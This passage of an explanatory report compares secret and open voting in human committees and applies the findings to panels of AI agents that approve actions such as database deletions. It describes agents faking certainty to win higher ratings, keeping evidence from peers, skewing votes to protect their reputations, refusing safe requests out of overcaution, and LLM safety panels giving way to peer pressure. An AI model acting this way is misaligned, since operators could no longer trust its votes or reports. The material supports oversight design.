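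The polls began in 1981, according to Security Council Report's *Power, Process and Participation* (2026). After 16 formal ballots had failed to choose between two candidates for secretary-general, the council's president, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, persuaded both to step aside. He then gave the permanent members blue papers for marking the new candidates they would discourage, and gave all fifteen members white papers for marking those they would encourage.

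By 2016 the Security Council's procedure was nearly as careful as the cardinals'. Members used identical pens and folded each ballot three times, and the president shredded the ballots in the room. Each ballot named only one candidate. In earlier polls a single ballot had listed them all, and Sievers and Daws explain in *Update Website of The Procedure of the UN Security Council* that "amateur detectives" on the council sometimes guessed who had cast a ballot from its pattern. With seven candidates and three options for each, there are 2,187 possible patterns, so few of the fifteen ballots would match. An agent that votes under a lasting pseudonym leaves the same kind of pattern across its votes.

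In some of the later polls, the permanent members vote on red paper so that members can see whether a veto is likely. In the tenth poll of 2026, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica received 11 positive and four negative votes, two of them from permanent members, according to the leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). Someone who knew only the total would give each member a 27% chance of having opposed Grynspan. Knowing the colours raises this to 40% for a permanent member and lowers it to 20% for any other. It also reduces the number of possible groups of four opponents from 1,365 to 450.

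Governments' known views further narrow down who could have cast the negative votes. On 16 October, in the first poll of the year with red ballots, each of the three leading candidates received two negative votes from permanent members. *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) adds that US officials had made clear that no candidate was ideal from the administration's point of view. Two negative votes among five members could come from any of ten pairs, but an observer convinced that one of the votes was American would have only four pairs left. In 1996 a single permanent member kept opposing Kofi Annan, and people widely believed it was France.

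The council can decide poll by poll how much to reveal. It went back to identical ballots on 30 October, in the first poll after the former UAE ambassador Lana Nusseibeh joined the race (Goldberg, *A Clear Frontrunner, But No Clear Winner*, 2026). On 20 November it used coloured ballots again (Goldberg, *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General*, 2026).

The tallies were supposed to stay secret too. According to Security Council Report's *First Security Council Straw Poll on UN Secretary-General Candidates* (2026), no UN staff would be in the room, no official record would be kept, and the president was expected to shred the ballots. Denmark, Greece and Latvia wanted to publish the results, but several other members objected. Each nominating country would learn only its own candidate's result and the highest and lowest scores.

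The results leaked anyway, as they had in 2016. Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 3rd straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026) gives figures from a campaign group, and two diplomats gave the Associated Press the October results. Shredding the ballots couldn't prevent this, because every delegation had heard the totals. They had all heard the same numbers, so the leaked figures didn't show who had talked. But even after the October leak, the Associated Press reported that nobody knew how each member had voted.

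### Judgments without dissents

Some courts keep their judges' votes secret by issuing a single judgment. The Court of Justice of the European Union often sits in groups of three or five judges, about the size of an agent panel. It deliberates in secret and publishes no vote count or dissents. Its judges need their governments' support for another term every six years, and secrecy makes it hard for a government to punish a judge for a vote. In a chapter of Elster's *Secrecy and publicity in votes and debates* (2015), Pasquale Pasquino compares courts that disclose their votes with courts that don't.

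Because the court never publishes a vote, outsiders can't build up a record of how each judge tends to decide, a protection that a ballot box can't give. They may still know a judge's earlier writings, but they have much less information than observers of the Security Council, where governments often announce their views.

The style of a joint text can still reveal who wrote it. US courts issue some opinions *per curiam*, in the name of the whole court, without saying who wrote them. In a 2013 article in the *Stanford Technology Law Review*, William Li, Pablo Azar and colleagues used signed Supreme Court opinions to train a program that predicts who wrote unsigned ones. The writer presumably agreed with the decision, but the style of the text can't show which other judges did. Dissenting justices can also make their votes public by signing their own opinions.

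A panel of agents could copy the courts by having one agent write a single statement of reasons for the outcome. Observers could then learn at most one agent's style. If five agents each wrote their own reasons, observers would have five texts to analyze, and classifiers can often identify which model wrote a text. The drawback is that a joint statement wouldn't show an auditor which agents had looked for a backup.

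### A backward tick in red ink

Most committees take much less trouble. In *Boardroom Voting*, Blanchard, Selker and Sherman (2020) describe a vote on a professor's tenure in which one of them took part. The 22 voters could easily see their neighbours' choices, the marks showed through the folded paper, and anyone could handle the ballots. One left-handed voter made distinctive backward ticks in red ink, which identified the ballot about as well as a signature. Identical pens would have removed the difference in ink, but the ticks would still have been recognisable.

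Blanchard and colleagues propose a paper ballot that people can mark in full view of one another. The voter folds the edges over to hide the names of the options, then turns the paper under a cloth until nobody else knows which side is which. The voter marks one side with a stamp drawn blindly from a bag. Each stamp prints a different abstract pattern, which is easy to recognise but hard to describe.

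When the ballots are laid out for counting, voters can find their own patterns and check that nobody has changed their votes, but they can't prove to a briber which ballot is theirs. A voter who was paid to vote yes but voted no can point to someone else's yes ballot. Blanchard and colleagues present the design as a proof of concept that still needs testing with real users.

This way of lying works less well in a group of five. It requires at least one other person to have voted as the briber wanted. And if two bribed voters point to the same ballot, the briber knows that at least one of them is lying.

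### When the rules require a ballot

Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, the manual of procedure that many American associations follow, members can't waive a secret ballot that their organisation's bylaws require, even unanimously. When the bylaws don't require one, any member can propose it. The proposal needs a second member's support and a majority vote, and members can't debate it.

The manual treats a roll call, which records each member's vote by name, as the exact opposite of a ballot. It reserves roll calls mainly for representative bodies and advises against them where members aren't responsible to a constituency. Mill made a similar distinction between parliaments and private clubs. By this test, agents would usually vote by roll call, because they vote on behalf of an operator or a client.

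When a secret ballot is optional, a member who asks for one may seem to have something to hide. A fixed rule spares voters from having to ask. The cardinals, for instance, may not change the main parts of their procedure even if they all agree.

An organisation can also stop using a rule without repealing it. The UN General Assembly's rules require a secret ballot to appoint a secretary-general, but the assembly usually appoints by acclamation. It last held a secret ballot in 1966, when U Thant won by 120 votes to none, so secrecy concealed little. For AI agents, software can apply a secret-ballot rule to every request without any agent having to ask for it.

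### Human and agent voters

| | Human voter | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting or style | Identical balls or pens remove most clues | A bare yes or no has no style, but written reasons do |
| Memory | The voter remembers the vote and may talk | The operator can erase the agent's memory, though logs may remain |
| Destruction of records | The committee can watch the only ballots burn | Copies may survive in backups or at the model's provider |
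| Guessing from known views | Observers use public statements, friendships and past behaviour | Observers can test the same model on hundreds of invented requests |
| Denying a vote | The voter can lie, if the tally leaves room for doubt | A log or a secret key can expose the lie |
| Repeatability | A second vote is a new decision | A fresh copy can repeat the vote with the same evidence |

Several human protections have close counterparts for agents. Agents can be limited to one-word ballots, which serve the same purpose as identical balls, and their votes can be shuffled before anyone reads them, just as the urn is shaken. A system can also count the encrypted ballots before decrypting any, as the scrutineers count folded ballots before opening them.

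Agents can keep a secret better than people in one respect, because an operator can make them forget it. The Security Council couldn't erase what fifteen delegations remembered, but He and Yu's software destroys an agent's container, including that copy's memory of the vote.

A cardinal can make up his mind privately and write down only a name. AI agents have no real counterpart to this privacy, because an agent's reasoning may stay in the operator's logs. Banning recording devices from the chapel protects the cardinals, who don't need the devices to vote. The same ban can't be applied to an agent, because the computer that produces its vote could also record it.

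Nobody can copy a committee member and ask the copy to vote again. In the first three straw polls of 2026, between 30 July and 18 September, Grynspan received ten, seven and nine positive votes from the same fifteen countries. By the second poll, the members knew the first result and had had three weeks to negotiate, so their later votes were poor evidence of how they had voted in July. A fresh copy of an agent knows nothing about the first vote, so rerunning it can reveal how the agent voted even if the ballot no longer exists.

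## What secret and open votes did to decisions in human committees

Committee members can vote badly even when nobody bribes or threatens them, because they want to look competent, a motive economists call "career concerns". A reputation for good judgement brings reappointment, promotion and the respect of colleagues. Most models of career concerns leave out the vote buyers in Dal Bó's model, so they test a separate argument for secrecy.

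In this research, a vote is secret if whoever judges the members, such as a government that decides on reappointments, cannot see it. Fellow members may still know how each member voted. A sealed vote that an auditor reads to rate the agents therefore counts as open.

### Judging members by the outcome alone

Levy (2007) found in *Decision making in committees* that secrecy makes members more likely to vote for the decision the voting rule already favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, members vote against it more often when their votes are secret, which makes the reform even harder to pass than the rule alone does. When outsiders can see individual votes, this effect disappears and the committee accepts more reforms.

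Each of the three members of Levy's committee judges a separate question, as Gersbach and Hahn (2008) note in *Should the individual voting records of central bankers be published?* A simplified version, in which three agents vote on deleting a database, shows how the lean arises. Agent 1 checks whether the database has a backup, agent 2 whether any program still uses it, and agent 3 whether the requester has permission to delete it. The deletion is safe only if all three answers are favourable, and it needs three yes votes. Each answer is favourable half the time, independently of the others. Half the agents are skilled and always find the right answer, while the other half have no information about it. The operator later learns the right answers and estimates how likely each agent is to be skilled. Each agent votes to make the operator's estimate of it as high as possible.

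If the operator can see who cast each vote, it compares each agent's vote with the right answer. A wrong vote proves that the agent is unskilled. A right vote raises the estimated probability that the agent is skilled from 50% to only 67%, since unskilled agents guess correctly half the time. An unskilled agent therefore expects an average estimate of 33% whichever way it votes, so it may as well vote at random.

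Now suppose the operator sees only the outcome. Approval still reveals that all three agents voted yes, but refusal reveals only that somebody voted no. If unskilled agents toss a coin, the operator's estimate for an agent becomes:

| Right answer to the agent's own question | Deletion approved | Deletion refused |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 67% | 46% |
| Unfavourable | 0% | 53% |

An agent's vote changes the outcome only if the other two vote yes. In that case, an unskilled agent expects 33% from voting yes (the average of 67% and 0%) and about 50% from voting no. Voting no is safer because the operator can't tell which of the three agents caused the refusal.

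Unskilled agents therefore stop voting at random and vote no. If they all did so every time, a yes vote would be such strong evidence of skill that an unskilled agent would benefit from occasionally voting yes. In equilibrium, unskilled agents vote yes about 2% of the time.

Of every 1,000 requests, 125 are safe. The panel with named votes approves 53 of them and 72 unsafe ones. The panel with secret votes approves 16 safe requests and about one unsafe one. A company that mainly fears losing a database would prefer the secret panel, even though it refuses almost seven in eight safe requests. But if a single yes were enough for approval, unskilled agents would nearly always vote yes, and the secret panel would approve 98% of all requests.

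So an operator that hides votes has to choose the voting rule carefully. Levy found that secret voting under the right rule can produce better decisions than open voting, partly because open voting distorts votes too. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2022) explain in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* that able members in Levy's model vote against the expected answer too often, because this sets them apart from less able ones. The unskilled agents in the example would imitate them. If yes were the right answer 60% of the time, a correct no would raise the operator's estimate that an agent is skilled to 83%, and a correct yes only to 56%. Unskilled agents would then vote no 20% of the time to appear skilled, even though yes is more likely to be right.

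The lean towards refusal depends on each agent judging a separate question. Suppose instead that all three judge whether the same deletion is harmful, and that it is harmful half the time. An unskilled agent's vote still matters only if the other two vote yes, but their votes are now evidence that the deletion is harmless. If unskilled agents toss a coin, two yes votes make it 90% likely to be harmless. The unskilled agent then expects to be rated 60% likely to be skilled if it votes yes and 39% if it votes no, so it votes yes. Specialists such as those in He and Yu's mixed panel partly resemble Levy's committee, whereas five copies with the same instructions resemble this second case. Hiding votes from whoever rates the agents could make the specialists more cautious and the copies less so.

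### Working harder, or pretending to know

*Information acquisition and transparency in committees* (Gersbach and Hahn, 2012) models members who, unlike Levy's, can improve their judgement by working harder to find the right answer. After the committee's first decision, the body that appointed it learns whether that decision was right and chooses which members to keep for a second term. If votes are open, it keeps those who voted correctly and dismisses the rest. If votes are secret, it sees only the outcome and has to treat all members alike.

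Let *p*(*e*) be the probability that a member with effort *e* votes correctly, *B* the value of another term and δ the discount for having to wait for it. When votes are public, a member keeps working until

$$\delta B\,p'(e)=1,$$

which means that the last unit of effort is worth just what it costs. When only the outcome is public, a better vote helps the member only if it decides the outcome. If *q* is the probability of that, the condition becomes

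$$\delta B\,q\,p'(e)=1.$$

On a committee of five whose members are each right 80% of the time, the other four split evenly in 15% of cases. Extra work that makes a member 10 percentage points more likely to vote correctly then raises that member's chance of reappointment by 10 points if votes are public, but by only 1.5 points if they are secret. Members therefore work less when votes are secret, and the first decision is worse.

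Publishing votes usually improves decisions in the second term too, because it shows which members to replace. The exception is when weaker members work so hard that their votes become almost as accurate as those of abler members, making the two groups hard to tell apart. Members are worse off when votes are published, since they work more and are less likely to keep their seats. Gersbach and Hahn suggest that this may explain why some committees resisted publication.

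The same two economists had reached the opposite conclusion in their 2008 paper, which assumed that ability is fixed. They were responding to a dispute about the European Central Bank, in which Buiter wanted individual votes published so that each banker would be accountable, while Issing feared that governments would then pressure the bankers. In their model, members can vote immediately or wait to see how others vote. Weaker members wait and follow those who know more when votes are secret, but vote immediately and pretend to know when votes are public, because waiting would look like ignorance.

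Suppose half of all members always know the right answer and the rest can only guess. If the guessers wait, a committee of five is wrong only when nobody knows the answer and the guesses fail, which happens 1.6% of the time. If the guessers vote immediately, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. Public votes make it easier to replace weak members later, but in this model that never makes up for the worse decisions beforehand.

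Whether publishing votes helps therefore depends partly on whether voting well takes work or talent. Public votes make members work harder when work is what matters, but when talent matters, they lead less talented members to hide their lack of it.

### Why committees close ranks

Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, modelled committees judged by people who never learn whether a decision was right. Two members decide whether to launch a project that, on average, does more harm than good. Competent members see the project's true value, so they always agree with each other, while incompetent members get an impression unrelated to its value. Nobody knows which members are competent. The project goes ahead only if both members vote for it.

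Disagreement looks bad because it proves that at least one member is incompetent. Suppose half of all members are competent, and a two-member committee launches a project only when both members have a good impression of it. Outsiders who see a launch will put each member's chance of being competent at 60%. If they see a rejection, which may reflect disagreement, they will put it at 45%. Two members with conflicting impressions know that each has only a 33% chance of being competent and that the project isn't worth launching. If they care enough about their reputations, they will sometimes launch it anyway to hide the disagreement. Outsiders who expect this will trust launches less, but a launch will still look better than a rejection.

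This is the opposite of the bias Levy describes, in which secrecy made members favour the decision that the rule made easy. Here, secrecy makes them favour the decision that requires agreement. An important difference is that outsiders can check the answers later in Levy's example. An approval panel lies somewhere in between, because people rarely discover mistaken refusals.

Visser and Swank give examples from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its former vice-chairman Frederick Schultz said members should argue in meetings "but close ranks in public." In a count by Chappell and colleagues, only 8% of policy votes between 1966 and 1996 were dissents, although members disagreed more often in their discussions.

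The laboratory evidence for this model is mixed. In Renes and Visser's (2024) *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, half the participants formed two-member committees and the other half rated the members' ability. As predicted, the raters thought better of committees that launched the project. But committees whose pay depended on the ratings launched bad projects no more often than committees whose pay did not. Some committees could also tell the raters how confident they were in the decision. In theory, the raters should have ignored these statements when members were paid for good ratings, since anyone can claim to be confident, but they gave higher ratings to members who expressed more confidence. The statements were partly honest, and the raters learned considerably more about ability with them than without.

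### Doubts that members keep to themselves

Fehrler and Hughes (2015), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested whether openness stops members from admitting what they don't know. They recruited 132 students in Zurich, who played 20 rounds in changing groups of two voters and one observer. In each round, the voters had to decide whether a jar was red or blue. Each voter had a 25% chance of being well informed and receiving a ball of the jar's true colour. The others received a ball that matched the jar only 55% of the time.

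The two voters told each other the colour of their balls, chatted for about 90 seconds and voted. Choosing red required both votes, so blue was the status quo. The observer then learned the jar's true colour and estimated how likely a voter was to be well informed. Voters earned money only from this estimate, not directly from a correct decision.

Fehrler and Hughes varied what the observer could see:

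| What the observer saw | Errors when the jar was blue | Errors when the jar was red | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, each vote and the discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

When the observer saw only the decision, both voters benefited from getting it right, and they were almost completely honest with each other. A poorly informed voter with a blue ball always switched to red when the other voter reported a red ball and claimed to be well informed.

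When the observer could follow the discussion, hardly anyone admitted to being poorly informed. About half the voters said nothing about how well informed they were, and 51% of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. Voters benefited from making the claim, which raised the observer's estimate by about 15 points, but so many claims were false that voters could no longer tell whom to trust. Fewer than half of the poorly informed voters with a blue ball switched when a partner reported red and claimed to be well informed. Switching also made voters look poorly informed, because a well-informed voter would never need to do it. When the jar was red and only one of two disagreeing voters was well informed, the group made the wrong choice 45% of the time, compared with never when votes were secret.

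The middle treatment resembles a panel that discusses in private and then votes by name. In theory, it should have worked as well as full secrecy, but it worked little better than full openness because 19% of the well-informed voters lied about the colour of their ball. These voters gained nothing if a partner voted correctly and stood out more if the partner voted wrongly.

Openness was less harmful than the study's title suggests. Blue corresponds to refusing a deletion, so errors with a blue jar correspond to harmful approvals, and openness made these much rarer. At these error rates, a company would do better with open voting if a harmful approval cost it more than about twice as much as a mistaken refusal. In the study, observers earned three times as much from a correct decision with a blue jar as from one with a red jar. On average, they earned slightly more from decisions under openness,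 but the difference was not statistically significant.

Openness protected the status quo here, which is the opposite of what Levy found, as Fehrler and Hughes point out in the 2016 version of *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*. Levy's committee members judge separate questions and don't talk. The students judged the same question and could discuss it, and secrecy let them agree to overturn the status quo when the evidence was strong enough. In Fehrler and Hughes's model, the voting rule doesn't matter under secrecy, because both voters share everything they know and then vote the same way.

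### Biased voters who can abstain

Real committee members often prefer one outcome regardless of the facts. For instance, a company with an agent on a shared panel gains when the panel approves the company's requests. Mattozzi and Nakaguma added such biases to the model and let members abstain.

Public voting discourages informed members, who know which answer is right, from voting for their own interests instead. But it also discourages uninformed members from abstaining, because an abstention shows that they don't know the answer. They would do best to abstain, but they vote anyway, usually for the side they favour. Mattozzi and Nakaguma conclude that public voting is better when biases are large, because it restrains informed members, and that secret voting is better when biases are small, because it lets uninformed members abstain.

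They tested this at the University of Bologna with 216 students, who played 30 paid rounds in committees of three. As in Zurich, each committee had to identify the correct colour, here blue or yellow. Each member had a 50% chance of learning the right answer and otherwise learned nothing. Everyone earned 10 points if the committee was right. Each member also had a favourite colour and earned a bonus if the committee chose it. The bonus was 1 point in the small-bias sessions and 14 points in the large-bias sessions.

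Nobody watched the votes in the experiment, so a payment for voting correctly stood in for reputation. Members received 1 point for this in the "secret" sessions and 9 in the "public" ones. The secret payment was smaller because, in the theory, outsiders who see only the tally divide the credit for correct votes among all the members. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to such payments, but it doesn't show how they behave when somebody is watching.

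If α is the value of a correct decision, γ the bonus for the favourite colour and *R* the payment for a correct vote, the theory predicts that uninformed members can all be willing to abstain only if

$$\gamma \le \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha-2R.$$

With a small bias, this holds in the secret sessions, where 1 is less than 5 − 2, but not in the public ones. Members can all be willing to vote for their favourite colour, even when they know it is wrong, only if

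$$\gamma \ge \alpha+2R.$$

With a large bias, this again holds only in the secret sessions, where 14 is more than 10 + 2. In theory, a committee decides correctly 94% of the time if its uninformed members abstain, 84% if they vote, and 50% if everyone votes for a favourite colour.

The share of correct decisions in the experiment was:

| | Secret | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Small bias, all rounds | 85.4% | 84.3% |
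| Small bias, last five rounds | 88.9% | 76.9% |
| Large bias, all rounds | 66.5% | 77.8% |
| Large bias, last five rounds | 64.8% | 83.3% |

Public voting was clearly better when the bias was large, as both rows show. Informed members whose favourite colour was wrong voted for the right one 79% of the time in public sessions but only 41% in secret ones. It is less certain that secret voting was better when the bias was small, because the difference is significant only in the last five rounds. Uninformed members abstained much more often in secret (50% of the time, compared with 22% in public), but many still guessed.

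Agents on the database panel can't abstain, so an agent with no idea has to guess. An "unsure" option would help only if choosing it didn't lower an agent's rating. Confidence scores like those in He and Yu's system can partly replace that option, but only if agents report them honestly.

### Figure skating and the Federal Reserve

Outside the laboratory, committees seldom change only one rule at a time, but figure skating comes closest to a direct test of secret votes. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said she had been under pressure to favour the Russian pair, apparently as part of a trade for votes in another event. The International Skating Union responded by publishing judges' marks without showing which judge had given each mark. It hoped judges would stop making deals if they could no longer check one another's marks. The change also made it much harder for journalists and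 fans to notice biased judges.

*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2014) compares skating results from before and after judges' marks became anonymous. It estimates the total advantage a skater gains from having a judge of the same nationality on the panel, including that judge's own bias and any votes the judge obtains from others. This advantage grew slightly after the reform. The union also introduced a new scoring system in those years, so anonymity may not have caused the increase, but the result gives no sign that hiding the names reduced favouritism. In 2016 the union voted to attach names to the marks again.

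The result fits Mattozzi and Nakaguma's finding that public voting works better when voters have strong biases, as the skating judges did. It also gives reason to doubt that secrecy breaks up vote trading, because judges who want to trade can still trust one another or check the totals, while outsiders lose their best evidence of trading.

The Federal Reserve's experience concerns secret discussion, though it is often cited in debates about secret voting. The votes of its monetary policy committee were already public. Until 1993, most members didn't know that staff kept word-for-word transcripts of their meetings. Under pressure from Congress, the committee then agreed to publish the transcripts with a delay of about five years. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, warned that members would move the real debate into "one-on-one pre-meeting discussions" and arrive with fixed positions. Fehrler and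 Hughes quote this account from Meade and Stasavage.

Meade and Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals once they knew the transcripts would be published. This matches the reluctance to share doubts in the Zurich experiment. However, Fehrler and Hughes point out that another group of economists used the same change to support a different model, so the change doesn't show which mechanism was at work.

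*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to analyse what members talked about, and compared newer members, who had more reputation to build, with long-serving ones. After 1993, the newer members came better prepared and covered more topics when discussing the state of the economy. When discussing what the committee should do, they took less part and spoke more like the chairman. Both theories about openness were therefore partly right, because it made members work harder and also made them conform. Newer members' measured influence on later discussion suggested that the benefit of extra preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

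This evidence is more relevant to whether an operator should keep and read its agents' discussions than to whether votes should be secret. Votes were public before and after 1993, so it doesn't show what would happen if a committee started hiding them.

### Voters with a record but no career

AI agents don't get promoted. Keeping a record of an agent's votes can't affect its next vote if its model doesn't change and it never sees the record. But an operator can create something like a career by training a model on its past votes, or by keeping the agents with the best records and replacing the others. Whatever behavior scores well under the operator's rules then becomes more common, even if no agent wants a good record.

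The argument about effort applies most directly. An agent can search more or less thoroughly for a backup before it votes, and a longer search uses more computing time. Suppose the operator trains all five agents by rewarding them when the panel is right and penalizing each one for its own searching. If each is right 80% of the time, correcting one agent's wrong vote changes the reward in only 15% of cases, while the penalty applies every time. Training would therefore favour less searching than if each agent were rewarded for its own correct vote. The training system has to know who cast each vote to reward agents individually, but the requester and the other agents don't need to know.

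Levy's mechanism is less likely to apply, because it requires somebody to estimate each agent's skill from the outcome, and an operator that rewards correct panel decisions directly has no need to do this. A more realistic danger is that penalising only harmful approvals makes agents too cautious. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2015) models members who suffer a penalty if they vote for something that turns out badly, such as advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration who support a drug that kills some users. In a large committee, a single vote rarely affects the decision but still exposes the member to blame, so the average penalty for approving easily exceeds the benefit of helping the group decide correctly. A vote on a panel of five matters more often, so a small penalty would distort it less.

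AI agents pretending to be sure could become a serious problem. In experiments by Fehrler and Hughes and by Renes and Visser, evaluators gave higher ratings to people who claimed to know more. If an operator trains an agent on ratings that people or other models give its written reasons, the agent may learn to sound certain whether or not it is.

Fehrler and Hughes paid their observers by a rule that an operator could use to prevent this. An observer who gave a probability of *P*% to what turned out to be true earned

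$$100-\frac{(100-P)^2}{100}$$

points. Applied to agents, the rule would give an agent that reports 90% confidence 99 points if its vote is right and 19 if it is wrong. Reporting 60% would earn 84 or 64. An agent whose votes are right 60% of the time would average 76 points by reporting 60% and only 67 by reporting 90%, so honest reports would score best. The operator would have to know which agent gave each score and whether each vote was right.

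*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between seeing an expert's actions and seeing the results of those actions. Experts whose superiors see their actions may ignore their own information and do what people expect an able expert to do. An operator creates the same incentive if it rates votes by how closely they match what a good reviewer would normally say. An agent that finds an unusual reason to refuse may then score badly for reporting it. The operator can avoid this by rating votes on results, such as whether a deleted database turned out to be still in use, though for refused requests it would have to test that separately.

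Scoring agents individually can also discourage them from sharing evidence when they talk before voting. The well-informed students who lied in Zurich gained nothing from helping their partners. If an operator keeps only the agents with the best voting records, an agent that tells the others about a missing backup improves the decision, but it also improves their records, so its own looks no better by comparison. Selection would then favour agents that keep evidence to themselves. Rewarding correct group decisions as well as individual votes would reduce this problem. Isolating voters, as He and Yu did, avoids it but also prevents the honest sharing of evidence seen among the students under secrecy.

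When the agents on a panel have five different owners, human career concerns return, because a supplier may lose a contract if its agent looks incompetent. Owners may also disagree about secrecy. In the Zurich experiment, observers estimated the chance that a voter was well informed. For well-informed voters, the average estimate was 61% when the observer saw everything and 54% when the observer saw only the decision. For poorly informed voters, the average rose from 29% to 37% when the observer saw only the decision. Since secrecy made poorly informed voters look better, the supplier of a weak agent has a reason to ask for secret votes.

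Five companies with competing interests also resemble the Bologna committees with a large bias. Those committees did better when members received more individual credit for correct votes. An outside auditor could give that credit without showing any company how the others voted.

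## Do AI agents vote differently when identities or votes are hidden?

A voting system can keep agents from seeing who wrote each answer or how others have already voted, and it can hide an agent's own vote from others. Most experiments on language models hide authors or earlier votes. A few tell agents whether their own votes are secret, but none appears to attach a real consequence to a vote and then use secrecy to protect the voter from it.

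### Hiding who wrote an answer

In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 answered graduate-level science questions as a group. Each agent could write an answer or vote for an existing one, and any new answer restarted the voting. By default, the agents saw each other only as labels such as "agent1" and could not see earlier votes. The researchers then changed one of these settings at a time.

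GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88.4% of the time when the answers carried the models' real names, up from 81.0% when the names were hidden. With names shown, its answer won on 40.9% of the questions instead of 29.8%, and the share of ties rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. At least two agents had voted for themselves in 43 of the 46 ties with names shown, compared with 22 ties with names hidden. The comparison doesn't show whether names made the group less accurate.

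When a panel votes yes or no on a deletion, only the requester has its own answer to favor. Self-voting is therefore mainly a risk on the panel shared by five companies, where the requester's agent also votes. Removing the requester's name would keep the other four agents from judging the request by who made it, but the requester's agent could still vote for its own request.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, found that smaller models usually lean the other way, towards their peers. They formed groups of five copies of one model. Each agent answered a question, saw one other agent's answer next to its own, and answered again. Normally, labels showed which answer was its own and which came from a peer. When the two answers differed, the researchers measured how often the agent switched to the peer's answer (*C*, for conformity) and how often it kept its own (*O*, for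 obstinacy). They then removed the labels and measured both again:

$$\text{identity bias} = (C-O)_{\text{with labels}} - (C-O)_{\text{without labels}}.$$

Because the agents are copies, neither answer deserves more trust on average, so *C* − *O* should be close to zero without labels. On medical questions with labels, the larger of two Qwen2.5 models switched to its peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time, so *C* − *O* was 0.608. Without labels, it was 0.024. The labels made agents more likely to side with the peer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four question sets.

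Choi and colleagues model an agent as adding up evidence for each answer. Suppose an agent deciding on a deletion starts with a weight of 3 for "no" and 2 for "yes". It adds 1 to "no" for its own earlier answer and 1 to "yes" for a peer's. The totals are now 4 to 3, so it votes no 57% of the time. If the label "peer" makes it count the other answer three times, the totals become 4 to 5 and it votes no only 44% of the time, even though the evidence about the deletion is the same.

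Removing the labels reduced new errors more than it reduced corrections. On the medical questions, the same Qwen model switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often, but from a wrong answer to a peer's right one only 14.9% less often.

Even a meaningless label can influence a model. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the answers of seven scripted peers, who all gave the same wrong answer. Without group labels, the models dropped their own answer for the peers' 13.3% of the time. With labels, the rate depended on which group the peers belonged to:

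| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" and "Green", with no explanation | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |

Distrust of outsiders helped here only because the outsiders were wrong. When a single outsider gave the right answer, the models followed their own group's wrong answer 21.4% of the time with labels, up from 16.7% without them. On a panel with agents from several suppliers, a correct warning from a rival's agent might therefore backfire if the voters can see where it came from. Asking the models to reason before answering lowered the rate without labels to 6.7% and removed most of the labels' effect.

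### Can a model recognise its own writing?

Removing names achieves less if an agent can recognise its own text. Outside classifiers can often identify the model behind a text, but it is unclear how well models can identify their own writing. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites two studies in which models recognised their own text more often than chance, and another in which ten models rarely did. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models scored below a 90% baseline when asked whether they had written a text, and most of them rarely answered yes.

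*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar split in earlier work. Panickssery and colleagues found that models could recognise their own text to some extent, that training could make them very good at it, and that models that were better at it also preferred their own answers more. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found that models chose whichever answer seemed best to them. That could explain why GPT-5 voted for itself 81% of the time even when the names were hidden, since it may have found the same reasoning convincing both when it answered and when it voted.

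A model may also respond differently to its own text even if it can't recognize the text as its own. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured models' entropy, or uncertainty about what to write next, after they read various texts. Entropy was lower after a model's own text than after another model's, even when all the models had instructions to write like a pirate. Llama 3.1 70B also had lower entropy when it read its text in the same role it had used to write it. Copies of one model with different roles might therefore respond differently to each other's reasons, though lower entropy doesn't mean that a model would vote for the text.

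A panel can avoid most of this problem by not showing voters each other's text until they have voted, as He and Yu do with isolated containers. Voters still see the request, and its style will be familiar to any voter that runs the same model as the requester.

### Hiding the votes already cast

When agents in *Beyond the Strongest LLM* could see earlier votes, the answer that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, compared with 54.1% when votes were hidden. For GPT-5's answers, the rate rose from 40.0% to 80.0%. Some agents gave the existing majority as a reason for their choice. Agents also saw the reasons for earlier votes, so some may have followed a good argument instead of the majority.

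Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, used a task much closer to approving a sensitive action. Six open models judged whether questions, conversations and described actions were safe, first alone and then after reading a message with lines from six peers. A panel flagged an item as unsafe if at least four of the six models did. The false alarms on harmless items were:

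| What the models saw | Average model | Panel of six |
|---|---|---|
| Only the item | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| Six peers who abstained | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| Six peers who called the item unsafe | 87.5% | 100% |

If six voters each wrongly flag a harmless item 87.5% of the time, at least four of them will wrongly flag it 97% of the time, even if their errors are independent. The real models had different error rates, from which Hu and Qu predicted a figure of 100%. Mixing models on a panel therefore doesn't protect against a message that all of them read.

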